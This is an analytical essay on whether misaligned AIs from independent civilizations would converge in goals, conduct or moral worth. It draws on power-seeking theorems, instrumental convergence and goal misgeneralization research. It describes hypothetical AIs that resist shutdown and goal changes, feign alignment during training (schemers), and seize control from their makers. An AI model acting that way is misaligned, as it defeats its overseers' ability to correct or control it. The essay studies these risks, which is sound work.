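# Whether misaligned AIs from different civilizations would produce the same kind of future

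## The claim and the terms it depends on

Superintelligent AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but companies on Earth are trying to. If intelligent life has arisen on other planets, some of it may try as well, without any contact with Earth. This raises the question of how much it matters who builds the AI.

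If a civilization succeeds in giving an AI its own values, the AI carries those values into the future, so it matters a great deal which civilization built it. The values of a hive-dwelling species on a distant planet may have little in common with human ones. If the civilization fails, a common view is that its identity hardly matters. On this view, a misaligned AI would pursue some simple goal of its own and seize resources to do it, and it would behave much the same wherever it came from. Replacing a failure on Earth with a failure on an alien planet would then barely change the value of the future.

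The reasoning behind this is about what reaches the future from the past. Write M for the makers and G for the goals of the AI they build. When alignment works, G depends on M, so a wide variety of makers gives a wide variety of futures. When it fails, and if the failure discards the makers' values completely, G no longer depends on M:

$$P(G \mid \text{misaligned}, M) = P(G \mid \text{misaligned})$$

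Misaligned AIs from different civilizations could draw their goals from the same distribution and still produce different kinds of future. If the distribution covers a billion different goals, two AIs will probably end up with different ones. For failures to resemble each other more than successes do, misaligned AIs must also either mostly want the same few kinds of thing or want different things that have about the same value. The assumption of a shared distribution is also open to doubt, since an AI that learned from its makers' data may keep some of their traits.

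### Aligned and misaligned, relative to the makers

An aligned AI is one that pursues what its makers would want on reflection, whoever they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, calls this target "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what a species would want if it knew more and had reflected longer. The target need not appeal to anyone else. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (Riché, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 fable about a species whose one passion is sorting pebbles into correct heaps. An AI that covered a galaxy in correct heaps for that species would be perfectly aligned.

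A misaligned AI pursues final goals that its makers would not endorse. *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) likewise does not count an AI as misaligned if it shares the values of the distant species that built it, even if those values are very different from human ones. Whether an AI is misaligned therefore depends on its relation to its makers, and does not by itself determine how good the result is. An AI takeover occurs when a misaligned AI permanently takes control of the future from the civilization that made it.

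An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with the final ones. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggests that an AI's final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely, or maximize the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The companion thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with widely different final goals will share many instrumental ones. The usual example is acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence that wants to claim every star.

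Independent civilizations have separate origins of life and no contact before they build advanced AI. A space-faring civilization settles other star systems and galaxies, and the term also covers an AI that has replaced its makers and does the settling itself. Whether independence is realistic depends partly on how fast settlers spread. Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, expect expansionist aliens to spread in all directions at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. The settlers would then arrive soon after the first light from their expansion, and observers on a planet in their path might see them coming for perhaps a few million years, which is brief on cosmic timescales.

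The same essay estimates that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away. It argues that intelligent life could have appeared on Earth about 100 million years sooner than it did, and that if resource-hungry civilizations were common much closer than that, one of them would already have consumed the planet. The essay calls these rough guesses. But if they are anywhere near right, most civilizations would build their AI long before they met anyone, and the meeting at the border would be between two finished AIs, or two civilizations that already had them.

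### Four meanings of "converge"

People who say that misaligned AIs "converge" may have any of four things in mind:

- Convergence of goals: separately built misaligned AIs have the same final goals.
- Convergence of conduct: they act alike, for example by gathering resources, whatever their final goals.
- Convergence of worth: their futures are about equally good or bad by a given moral standard, even if the contents differ.
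- Same odds: human-made and alien-made misaligned AIs are draws from one distribution, so their expected worth is equal although single cases may differ.

Misaligned AIs can behave alike even when their final goals differ, as two of Bostrom's examples illustrate. Suppose that Earth's failed AI maximizes paperclips and an alien planet's failed AI calculates pi. Both may spread through their galaxies in much the same way, because more matter and energy would let the first make more paperclips and the second build more computers to calculate more digits.

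Whether the futures converge in worth depends on what else those galaxies contain and on who is judging. If only conscious lives count, two futures without any are both worth nothing. But if the pi calculator runs minds that can suffer because that is the most efficient way to compute, its future is far worse than the paperclip future by the same standard, even though its goal and expansion are unchanged. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) reproduces a 2023 comment in which the philosopher Will MacAskill makes the general point that a misaligned AI that promotes suffering is a lot worse than one that promotes something valueless.

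Two futures can also be equally valuable even if the AIs that produce them behave very differently. Suppose the alien AI's only goal is to compute the first trillion digits of pi. It kills its makers to secure the hardware, finishes the computation and stops, leaving the surrounding stars untouched. Earth's paperclip maximizer converts every star it can reach into paperclips. The standard that counts only conscious lives scores both futures at zero, setting aside anyone who might later settle the untouched stars.

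Misaligned AIs with the same goal can still act differently and produce futures of different moral worth. If two planets each produce a paperclip maximizer, but one has empty space around it and the other is surrounded by an older civilization it cannot defeat, the first will expand and the second may have to bargain for steel. If both planets instead produce pi calculators, one may run on lifeless circuits and the other on suffering minds.

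The last sense, same odds, concerns what could have happened as well as what did. Suppose a failed training run on either planet has a 90% chance of producing a paperclip maximizer and a 10% chance of producing a pi calculator. A judge who gives some credit for mathematics scores a pi future at 10 and a paperclip future at 0, so the expected score of a failure is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 on both planets. If Earth gets paperclips and the aliens get pi, the actual scores are 0 and 10 even though the odds were the same. Two futures can also score the same when the odds differ. If Earth's methods could produce only paperclip maximizers and the aliens' methods only pi calculators, a judge who cares only about conscious lives would score both futures equally.

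### What substitution requires

A near substitute can replace another thing with little change in value, so the substitution claim is about value. It requires convergence of worth, or at least the same odds. Convergence of conduct may be the easiest of the four to argue for, but it is not sufficient, as the example of the suffering minds shows. Convergence of goals would help considerably but is not strictly necessary.

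Saying that worth converges is a stronger claim than saying that the odds are the same. If worth converges, someone who learned exactly what each AI wanted would still be indifferent between them. If only the odds are the same, that person would be indifferent before learning this but would usually have a preference afterwards. The weaker condition may be enough for decisions made today, because nobody can inspect an AI that does not exist yet. Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value needs even less, only that the average value be the same for both AIs.

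The comparison has to hold the moral standard and the amount of space fixed. Paperclips and digits of pi may be equally valuable by a standard that counts conscious lives, but they are not by the paperclip maximizer's own standard. An AI that takes twice as many galaxies may do twice the good or harm, so Riché compares civilizations by expected value per unit of resources. The comparison of misaligned AIs should use the same measure and treat how much each would seize as a separate question.

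The substitution claim compares misaligned AIs from different civilizations with each other. It is easy to confuse this with comparing a misaligned AI to an alien civilization. When Riché argued that humanity's future and an alien civilization's future have similar expected value, someone asked whether letting a misaligned AI loose would then be much like letting another civilization take over. Riché answered that humanity and alien civilizations are random draws from the civilizations able to settle space, each with some chance of aligning its AI to good values, and that misaligned AIs "are not sampled from this distribution". That seems right, and it doesn't affect the substitution claim. Someone can accept the claim and still think that an average alien civilization would produce a far better future than any misaligned AI, whether from Earth or elsewhere.

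### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of warnings against picturing AI as a kind of person. Bostrom's 2012 paper borrows Yudkowsky's example of old pulp science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a giant insect would share human tastes. Bostrom then argues that an AI could be "far less human-like in its motivations than a space alien". An evolved alien might well care about food, injury or its offspring, and might resent free-riders if it belonged to a social species, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

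This contrast between evolved species and artificial minds supplies only half of the substitution claim, because if an AI can have almost any final goal, misaligned AIs could differ from one another more than evolved species do. *Alien Values*, a 2020 encyclopedia entry that Riché also quotes, similarly concludes that the range of possible values is wider if we don't assume that an alien evolved. The only remark in Bostrom's paper that points the other way is that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into an AI than a human-like set of values. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis supports convergence of conduct but has no direct bearing on worth.

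In 2022, Soares and Bensinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that studies AI risk, turned the contrast into a ranking that put misaligned AI well below a random alien species. Their essay sorts possible futures into seven grades. It gives aliens with aligned AI a noticeable chance of landing in six of them, but a misaligned AI from Earth a noticeable chance of landing in only two, a narrower range, as the claim predicts.

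The essay also relies on the same-odds assumption without defending it. To estimate how things would go if humans never built superintelligence, it combines three possibilities: a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over this region of space, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep it. The essay lists no separate odds for the alien-built AI, but its total is correct, to within rounding, if that AI gets exactly the same odds as a misaligned AI from Earth. For example, one grade covers futures that are no worse than empty space and contain little or no conscious experience. The essay's odds for this grade are 5 in 73 under human control, 25 in 92 under aliens and 9 in 10 under misaligned AI, so the weighted sum is 0.2 × 5/73 + 0.5 × 25/92 + 0.3 × 9/10, or about 0.42. The published total is 14 in 33, which is also about 0.42.

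Other writers do something similar. Finnveden's essay presents a theory of cooperation between agents too far apart to interact, and sorts those agents into humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs. Aligned AIs go in their makers' class, while all misaligned AIs share a class regardless of who built them. Finnveden groups them this way because of how such agents make decisions, and does not say that their futures are equally valuable. In *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the original poster supposes that a rogue AI would turn the nearby galaxies into paperclips or something similar, worth about nothing. One commenter guesses that people have considered questions about aliens much more than the published literature suggests, but knows of no thinking that goes much deeper than the opening post.

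The longest work on related questions is Riché's 2025 series of posts, *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, which examines how much would be lost if alien civilizations settled the space that humanity might have settled. According to the first post, no existing work had compared the value of human and alien space-faring civilizations in depth. Riché argues that the beings who build such civilizations would be similar, because competition and selection narrow the range of beings who ever do so, but acknowledges not reviewing the arguments against this. If the argument succeeds, it weakens the first half of the substitution claim, that aligned futures would differ widely.

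The series has less on misaligned AIs. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring* (2025), Riché assigns negligible value to their futures and calls this a "middle-ground assumption", noting that Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano have argued that the value may be positive, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have mentioned that it may be negative. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett suspects that much of the confidence in low values comes from the paperclip maximizer, a stereotype that leads people to expect "random" or alien-like preferences from any AI not aligned with extraordinary care.

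## Why different goals may lead to the same conduct in space

Instrumental convergence, the argument about what a misaligned AI would do, does not depend on the example of the paperclip maximizer, which may be a poor guide to what such an AI would want. The argument covers more than gathering resources.

Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of this argument in *The basic AI drives*. Omohundro argues that a goal-seeking system has reason to model its own operation and improve itself, and that a self-improving system will come to state its goals precisely and act on them much as a rational economic agent would. Almost all such systems would then protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, unless the designers explicitly counteract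 them. Four years later, Bostrom gave a similar list: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

The AI that calculates pi shows how each item follows. If someone switches it off, it calculates no more digits, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. If its makers rewrite it to want paperclips, it will stop calculating, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Faster algorithms and better chips would give it more digits for the same energy, and more matter and energy would let it run more computers. A pi calculator built by aliens would have the same reasons because it would face the same physics.

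### A theorem about power

Examples like this cannot show how common such goals are among all the goals an AI might have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) addresses that question with a theorem. It models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which the world is in one of a finite number of states and each action fixes the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state and stands for the agent's final goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The question is which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

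Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, where the agent will stay forever. The right branch leads to a junction from which it can go on to any one of three end states. An agent that cares only about the long run takes whichever branch contains the end state with the highest reward. If the four rewards come independently from one continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so

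$$P(\text{right is optimal}) = \frac{3}{3+1} = \frac{3}{4}$$

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. With a thousand end states on the right and one on the left, the probability would be 1000/1001.

The theorem does not require independent draws. It applies to any reward function and covers every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them, and in 18 of those the 10 goes to a state on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that a similar majority exists whenever the long-run outcomes available through one option include a copy of those available through another, plus at least one more that could be uniquely best. The two sets must also not overlap with the remaining outcomes. In the video game Pac-Man, which they use as an example, the game enters one final state when a ghost catches the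 player, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

"Power" in this framework is roughly the most reward an agent could earn from a given position, averaged over many reward functions. Agents do not always seek power in this sense, so power-seeking is not built into the definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case where one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with only 1/3. An agent that can reach its favorite outcome directly would take longer to get there by going through the more powerful position.

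The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments, while trained AIs are rarely optimal and the real world is neither small nor fully observable. It also assumes an agent that maximizes average reward over the long run. An agent at the fork that cared only about its next step would compare the first state on each branch and be equally likely to go either way. The results cover avoiding shutdown, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. They expect their main conclusions to generalize.

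In the fork, each end state also has its own separate value to the AI. A real AI may not care about most of the differences between them. If it only wants a certain theorem to have a proof, and the proof exists in all four end states, it gains nothing from the extra options on the right.

### From the fork to other galaxies

Expanding into space looks a lot like taking the right branch, because an AI that controls a billion galaxies can still decide to use only one. It keeps most of the options it had at home and gains many more. But it has to build probes, wait for them to arrive, and risk that they fail or that copies of itself drift from its goal. Whether it expands depends on how much more of what it wants it could get with the extra matter and energy.

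For the paperclip maximizer, twice the galaxies means twice the paperclips, with no upper limit. Other goals have diminishing returns. Suppose an AI's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the resources it controls, so that going from one galaxy to ten is worth as much to it as going from ten to a hundred. It would still prefer more resources, but it would take fewer risks to get them. Suppose each AI could choose between a hundred galaxies for certain and a gamble that gives it a one-in-a-million chance of a billion galaxies and one galaxy otherwise. The paperclip maximizer would gamble because its expected total is about 1,001 galaxies, while the logarithmic AI would take the hundred. So two AIs that both want to expand forever might expand in different ways.

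The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares an AI's final goals to the destinations of drivers, almost all of whom need to stop for fuel at some point. This is a good argument that most AIs would want some resources, but a driver needs only one tank at a stop. The conclusion that an AI would claim every star requires the further assumption that no amount of resources would be enough for its goal. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects that a rogue AI in control of Earth would pursue its goals by colonizing the galaxy, which seems right for goals of that kind.

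If enough AIs or civilizations do expand, the large-scale result is easy to model without knowing what any of them wants. The cosmologist S. Jay Olson treats expanding civilizations like bubbles in a phase transition, such as bubbles of steam in boiling water. They start at scattered points, each grows outward at some speed, and eventually they fill the available space. A stripped-down version shows the logic. Ignore the expansion of the universe, and let n be the number of new expanders that appear per unit of volume per unit of time, and v the speed at which each one spreads. The share of space that nobody has reached by time T is then

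$$\exp\left(-\int_0^T n\,\frac{4\pi}{3}v^3(T-t)^3\,dt\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{\pi}{3}\,n\,v^3\,T^4\right)$$

Because T enters as a fourth power, the time needed to fill a given share of space depends only weakly on how common expanders are. If they were sixteen times rarer, filling the same share would take twice as long. Distant galaxies are receding in the real universe, so very rare expanders might never fill that share. Olson's models take this expansion into account. The formula does not include final goals, so an astronomer predicting how much of the sky had been settled would need only the rate and the speed, and could treat paperclip maximizers and pi calculators as the same.

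### What the critics dispute

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence supports predictions this strong. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve various aims, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and might fail. A common reply is that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few is already assuming something about the AI's desires.

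Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia to see what follows from rationality alone. Sia's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, which can concern anything about how the world goes, including Sia's own choices. In a single decision between two options with different consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. On this model, if Sia faces a one-off choice between expanding and staying home, each is equally likely.

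In sequences of choices, however, Gallow and Turner's group agree that a random agent is biased toward keeping choices open. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. This is the fork example with more branches. If there are ten prizes, Sia takes the first only if it beats the other nine, which has a probability of one in ten. Gallow also finds a bias toward preserving one's desires and, under a further assumption about how the desires are distributed, one toward leaving less to chance, but none toward survival, technology or resources as such. For example, if Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with the same choice again after each survival, the bias toward more choices favors playing roulette.

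Expansion probably brings both more resources and more choices, since each new star system requires new decisions about how to use it. Gallow would still object that a bias toward an outcome does not make that outcome likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either.

This disagreement is largely about which goals count as typical. If an AI may care about every detail of history, including its own actions, then it is as likely to dislike launching probes as to like it, and the coin toss makes sense. If it cares only about some product, such as paperclips or digits, its only concern about the probes themselves is the resources they use, and the case for expansion is much stronger. Nobody builds an AI by picking a goal at random from either set, so the mathematics cannot settle the disagreement.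 Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, which makes some reward functions more likely than others. Finding out whether failed training tends to produce simple, product-like goals would require studying training itself.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But one real option rarely includes everything another offers, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what agents with random goals prefer.

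The proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. With ten possible outcomes, for example, the first kind lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first, because the second would leave a 1/12 chance of the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Both agents seek power, but they would behave differently, and an observer who didn't know their goals could not say which choice was more likely.

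These differences shrink as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than that, so Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of AIs with a good chance of getting close to it. It may be of little use for AIs in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other attractive options. This somewhat favors the claim about space, because an AI that has already taken over its planet and has no neighbors within a hundred million light-years is about as near to absolute power as any agent could get. The prediction would be weakest at the borders where expanding AIs meet. Tarsney adds that an agent might still not seek more power if its prospects without it were already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it were very large.

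Other critics target particular steps in the argument. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines the formal results and, on Tarsney's reading, finds no strong support in them for worries about catastrophe. Tarsney notes that Thorstad and Gallow both find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but do not claim to have shown that it is false.

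Goal preservation has drawn a separate objection, which matters here because settling other galaxies takes millions of years. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In an online critic's simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and doesn't on the second, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has. The critic replies that she acts irrationally when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and needs to keep the goal to get one.

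The critic seems right about agents that judge the future by their present goals, which is how most people imagine a paperclip maximizer. Such an agent would compare how many paperclips will ever exist if it keeps its goal with how many will exist if it doesn't. Southan replied to critics that preserving a goal usually is rational, and that the paper claims only that abandoning one is not irrational. The paper does not predict that AIs will abandon their goals. Another commenter observed that an agent that judged each moment by the goal it had then would want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy, if it could. Such an AI might have little reason to expand into space.

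### Misaligned AIs that might not expand

The AI from earlier that stops after a trillion digits of pi has a satiable goal, meaning one it can complete. An AI with such a goal might still expand. If it were told to make exactly a million paperclips, it could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, and a larger computer might reduce the doubt. But once it is 99.9999% sure, more checking can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million, so even a slight dislike of effort or risk would stop it. Defense might be a better reason to expand, if it expects others to arrive one day and interfere with the paperclips.

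Local goals concern a particular place. An AI that wants one mountain range to stay exactly as it is has no use for distant galaxies, except perhaps as a buffer. Short-term goals give an AI less reason to pursue resources that take a long time to obtain. Gallow's example is an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would only delay the delivery. Milder impatience is enough to rule out intergalactic travel. Suppose an AI values each year 1% less than the one before. A resource that arrives in ten years keeps about 90% of its value. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so its resources would keep at most 0.99 raised to the power of 2.5 million of their value, which is roughly 1 divided by a number with almost 11,000 digits. This AI might settle some nearby stars but never travel to other galaxies.

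Some AIs might be unable to expand even if their goals required it. In the 2025 series on alien civilizations, Riché argues that destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and surviving afterwards, so AIs will probably be capable of the first before the second. Intellectual work will probably be automated first and might be enough to cause an extinction, but an AI on its own would also need manual work to keep its power stations and chip factories running. An AI that failed at this would have ended its makers' civilization without replacing it. However, most AIs that understood this weakness would wait until they could manage alone, in order to preserve themselves. The exceptions would be AIs that misjudge their strength, expect their makers to replace them soon, or have a goal they can complete before they break down.

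Riché also suggests that AIs fighting each other might have only milliseconds to respond. Current systems perform better with more time to compute, so AIs could be much less capable in such a conflict than usual, although they might prepare strategies in advance.

Finally, makers may train their AIs not to value survival or long-term influence, for instance by rewarding modesty, low impact or impatience. Riché concedes that this training may not have worked on a misaligned AI, especially if the AI was only pretending to share its makers' goals. Finnveden similarly argues that if an AI trained for obedience disempowers humanity anyway, its trainers evidently had little control over its values. Training for restraint is therefore least likely to have worked on the AIs that take over.

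In the series' calculations, Riché assumes that Earth's AI will certainly expand if alignment succeeds and has a 50% chance of expanding if alignment fails. Riché does not derive the 50%, and uses it whether the chance of alignment is one half or one in a hundred. The 50% may be low for AIs that achieve a lasting takeover, since many of the reasons above apply only to odd or badly timed AIs. In any case, the exact figure would make little difference at large scales, because halving the number of expanders in the simplified bubble model lengthens the time needed to fill space by only about 19%.

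The substitution claim can also hold if half of all misaligned AIs never leave their home planet, provided the share is the same whether humans or aliens built them. The odds would differ if some species' AIs were more likely to stay than others'. For example, a species that automated its factories long before its laboratories would leave fewer AIs stranded, and one that trained its AIs heavily against self-preservation might produce more that never left.

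### Aligned AIs gather resources too

The argument for gathering resources also applies to aligned AIs. An AI that faithfully served the pebble-sorting species would want more stars to make more correct heaps, and one that faithfully served humans might want them so that more people could live around them. Some makers would want restraint, such as leaving inhabited planets alone or part of space untouched, and their aligned AIs would respect that. But since the pressure to expand generally applies to both aligned and misaligned AIs, it cannot explain why misaligned AIs would resemble each other more than aligned ones do.

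Turner and colleagues compare their result to turnpike theory, a branch of economics that studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. The theory is named after toll roads, where drivers with different destinations may share the fastest route for most of the journey and separate only near the end. AIs with different goals might likewise build the same probes and take the same galaxies for millions of years. Their behavior would diverge when they began to use what they had gathered, and most of the value of the future, good or bad, depends on that use.

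## Whether failed training leads to the same simple goals

What an AI does with its galaxies depends on its final goals, which with current methods come from training rather than from developers writing them in. Developers give the AI tasks, score what it does, and let an automatic procedure adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which makes many small changes, each in the direction that improves the score fastest. The score depends only on the AI's behavior, so two AIs with different goals can get identical scores throughout the same training.

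### How training produces a proxy goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a maze. Developers reward an AI for reaching a door, and all the doors in training happen to be red. An AI that wants to reach doors and an AI that wants to reach red things take the same path during training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the second AI heads for the red objects just as skillfully. It has learned a proxy goal, which led to good performance in training but is not what its developers wanted. Similarly, a cleaning robot might learn to want to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It would clean well until it realized that it could scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

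More varied training would catch some of these mistakes, but a few unusual cases may not be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the true goal is to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner where the cheese usually lies. If the cheese were elsewhere in only one maze in a thousand, an agent that always went to the corner would miss at most a thousandth of the reward. The paper proves that training for the highest average reward can leave the wrong goal in place when such cases are rare enough. It proposes training to minimize the largest shortfall in reward in any situation, instead of the average shortfall.

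A proxy goal can also reduce the amount of computation an AI needs. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain leads to much the same behavior with far less computation.

Red doors and dusty floors are accidents of a particular training process, and there is no reason to expect the same accidents on another planet. Other proxies might depend less on the details of training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player uses a ladder on the way to a key. The agent learned from an estimated reward that gave credit for being in a promising position, so it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, treating a means as an end.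 If advanced AIs make the same mistake with means that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources or knowledge, an AI from Earth and an alien AI could end up wanting the same things for their own sake after completely different training. But the agent in the game became attached to a specific place on a specific ladder, and nobody knows whether a more capable AI would generalize from means like that to resources in general.

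### Whether training prefers simple goals

The usual argument that failed training would lead to similar goals is that learning favors simple solutions, meaning those that are short to describe. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more misaligned goals than aligned ones fit the training data, so a very simple goal is more likely to be found among the misaligned ones. They expect several misaligned AIs to be simpler than any aligned one. They also think almost every learning procedure would favor simple solutions, and this would presumably include procedures invented by aliens.

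There is good evidence that neural networks, the systems behind current AI, favor simplicity in some sense. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which untrained networks with random parameters computed simple functions more often than complicated ones. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that a standard method of keeping a network's parameters small strongly favors functions that a short program could compute.

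However, these results are about everything the network computes, including its knowledge and skills, not only its goal. An AI with a very simple goal might need extra machinery to do well in training, for example to work out when to hide the goal. The usual explanation of why a preference for simplicity works also fits goals poorly. The preference helps a learner make predictions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but, as Carlsmith notes, there is no true goal for the learner to discover.

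Carlsmith also estimates how much capacity an AI would save by having a simpler goal. Take a network with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up about a million parameters on average, so an AI that could do without honesty would save a millionth of its capacity. But the AI has to understand honesty to deal with its makers, so it can save only the difference between aiming at one concept it already has and aiming at another. If it has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a quadrillion, a label of 50 binary digits can pick out any of them. At one parameter per digit, the largest saving would be about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion.

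A tiny advantage could still matter if nothing else favored one goal over another. Carlsmith considers "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would score equally well, because both would behave well to gain power. Further training could therefore turn one into the other without affecting the score. The goal might drift at random, or a slight preference for simplicity might gradually simplify it until it became the simplest long-term goal.

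Carlsmith illustrates the second possibility with the goal "maximize hydrogen". If training selects very strongly for simple goals, the route it takes doesn't affect the result, and maximizing hydrogen is the simplest long-term goal, then an AI could end up wanting hydrogen even though its training was all about gold coins. This would support the substitution claim, since hydrogen is the same on every planet. But Carlsmith is skeptical and expects a goal closer to the training, such as wanting gold things forever. The scenario also partly undermines itself, because an AI that knew further training would replace its goal with hydrogen would have much less reason to play along with training.

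People who expect alignment to fail often combine the argument from simplicity with the argument that wrong goals vastly outnumber right ones. Carlsmith responds to the second argument on its own by noting that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, yet people build cars. If there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent cut the options in half, a hundred extra steps would make up the difference, and large training runs may take more than a million steps.

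The two arguments for expecting alignment to fail have opposite implications for whether failures are alike, regardless of how strong either argument is. If alignment fails because there are so many wrong goals, two misaligned AIs will probably end up with different ones, but if it fails because wrong goals are shorter to describe, they may well end up with the same one.

### How often two AIs would share a goal

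Suppose that failed training gives goal number k with probability p<sub>k</sub>, on Earth and on an alien planet alike. The probability that two independent AIs end up with the same goal is

$$P(\text{same goal}) = \sum_k p_k^2$$

If the simplest goal has a probability of 1/2, the next simplest 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the chance that the two AIs share a goal is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which equals 1/3. So even with a very strong preference for simplicity, they have different goals two times out of three. If instead ten goals have a probability of 8% each and the remaining 20% is spread over a huge number of others, the chance of a match is 10 × 0.08², or about 6%.

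The sum cannot be larger than the probability of the most likely goal. Two misaligned AIs would therefore have a better than even chance of sharing a goal only if one goal accounted for more than half of all failures.

One commenter in an online discussion of what space-faring civilizations would value expects nearly the opposite. The commenter starts by treating all possible values as equally likely. The range then narrows because natural selection favors values that help organisms reproduce, cultures develop in some directions more than others, and civilizations that destroy themselves or have no interest in space drop out. A misaligned AI undoes some of this narrowing, so the commenter expects its values to be closer to the original even spread. Misaligned AIs would then have less in common with each other than aligned ones do, although the odds of an AI ending up with any particular values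 would still be the same in every civilization, because an even spread doesn't depend on who built the AI.

A "completely random" goal is hard to define. There are infinitely many possible goals, so they can't all have the same probability above zero, because the total would be infinite. One could instead choose the instructions at random. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a construction by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of complexity, that amounts to running a computer program written by coin flips. A given program of 10 binary digits comes up once in 1,024 tries, and one of 30 digits about once in a billion. Choosing each digit with even odds therefore strongly favors whatever a short program can specify. So "completely random" can mean that all goals are about equally likely or that a few short ones dominate, depending on whether the goal or the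 program is chosen at random, and training an AI isn't much like either process.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned AI's goals to be strange and complicated, like human tastes. Evolution favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented ice cream and then sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for could hardly have predicted either. If AIs' goals are similar byproducts of training, two AIs are very unlikely to have exactly the same ones. If the goals depended on twenty independent details, each with two equally likely options, the chance that two AIs would agree on all of them would be about one in a million.

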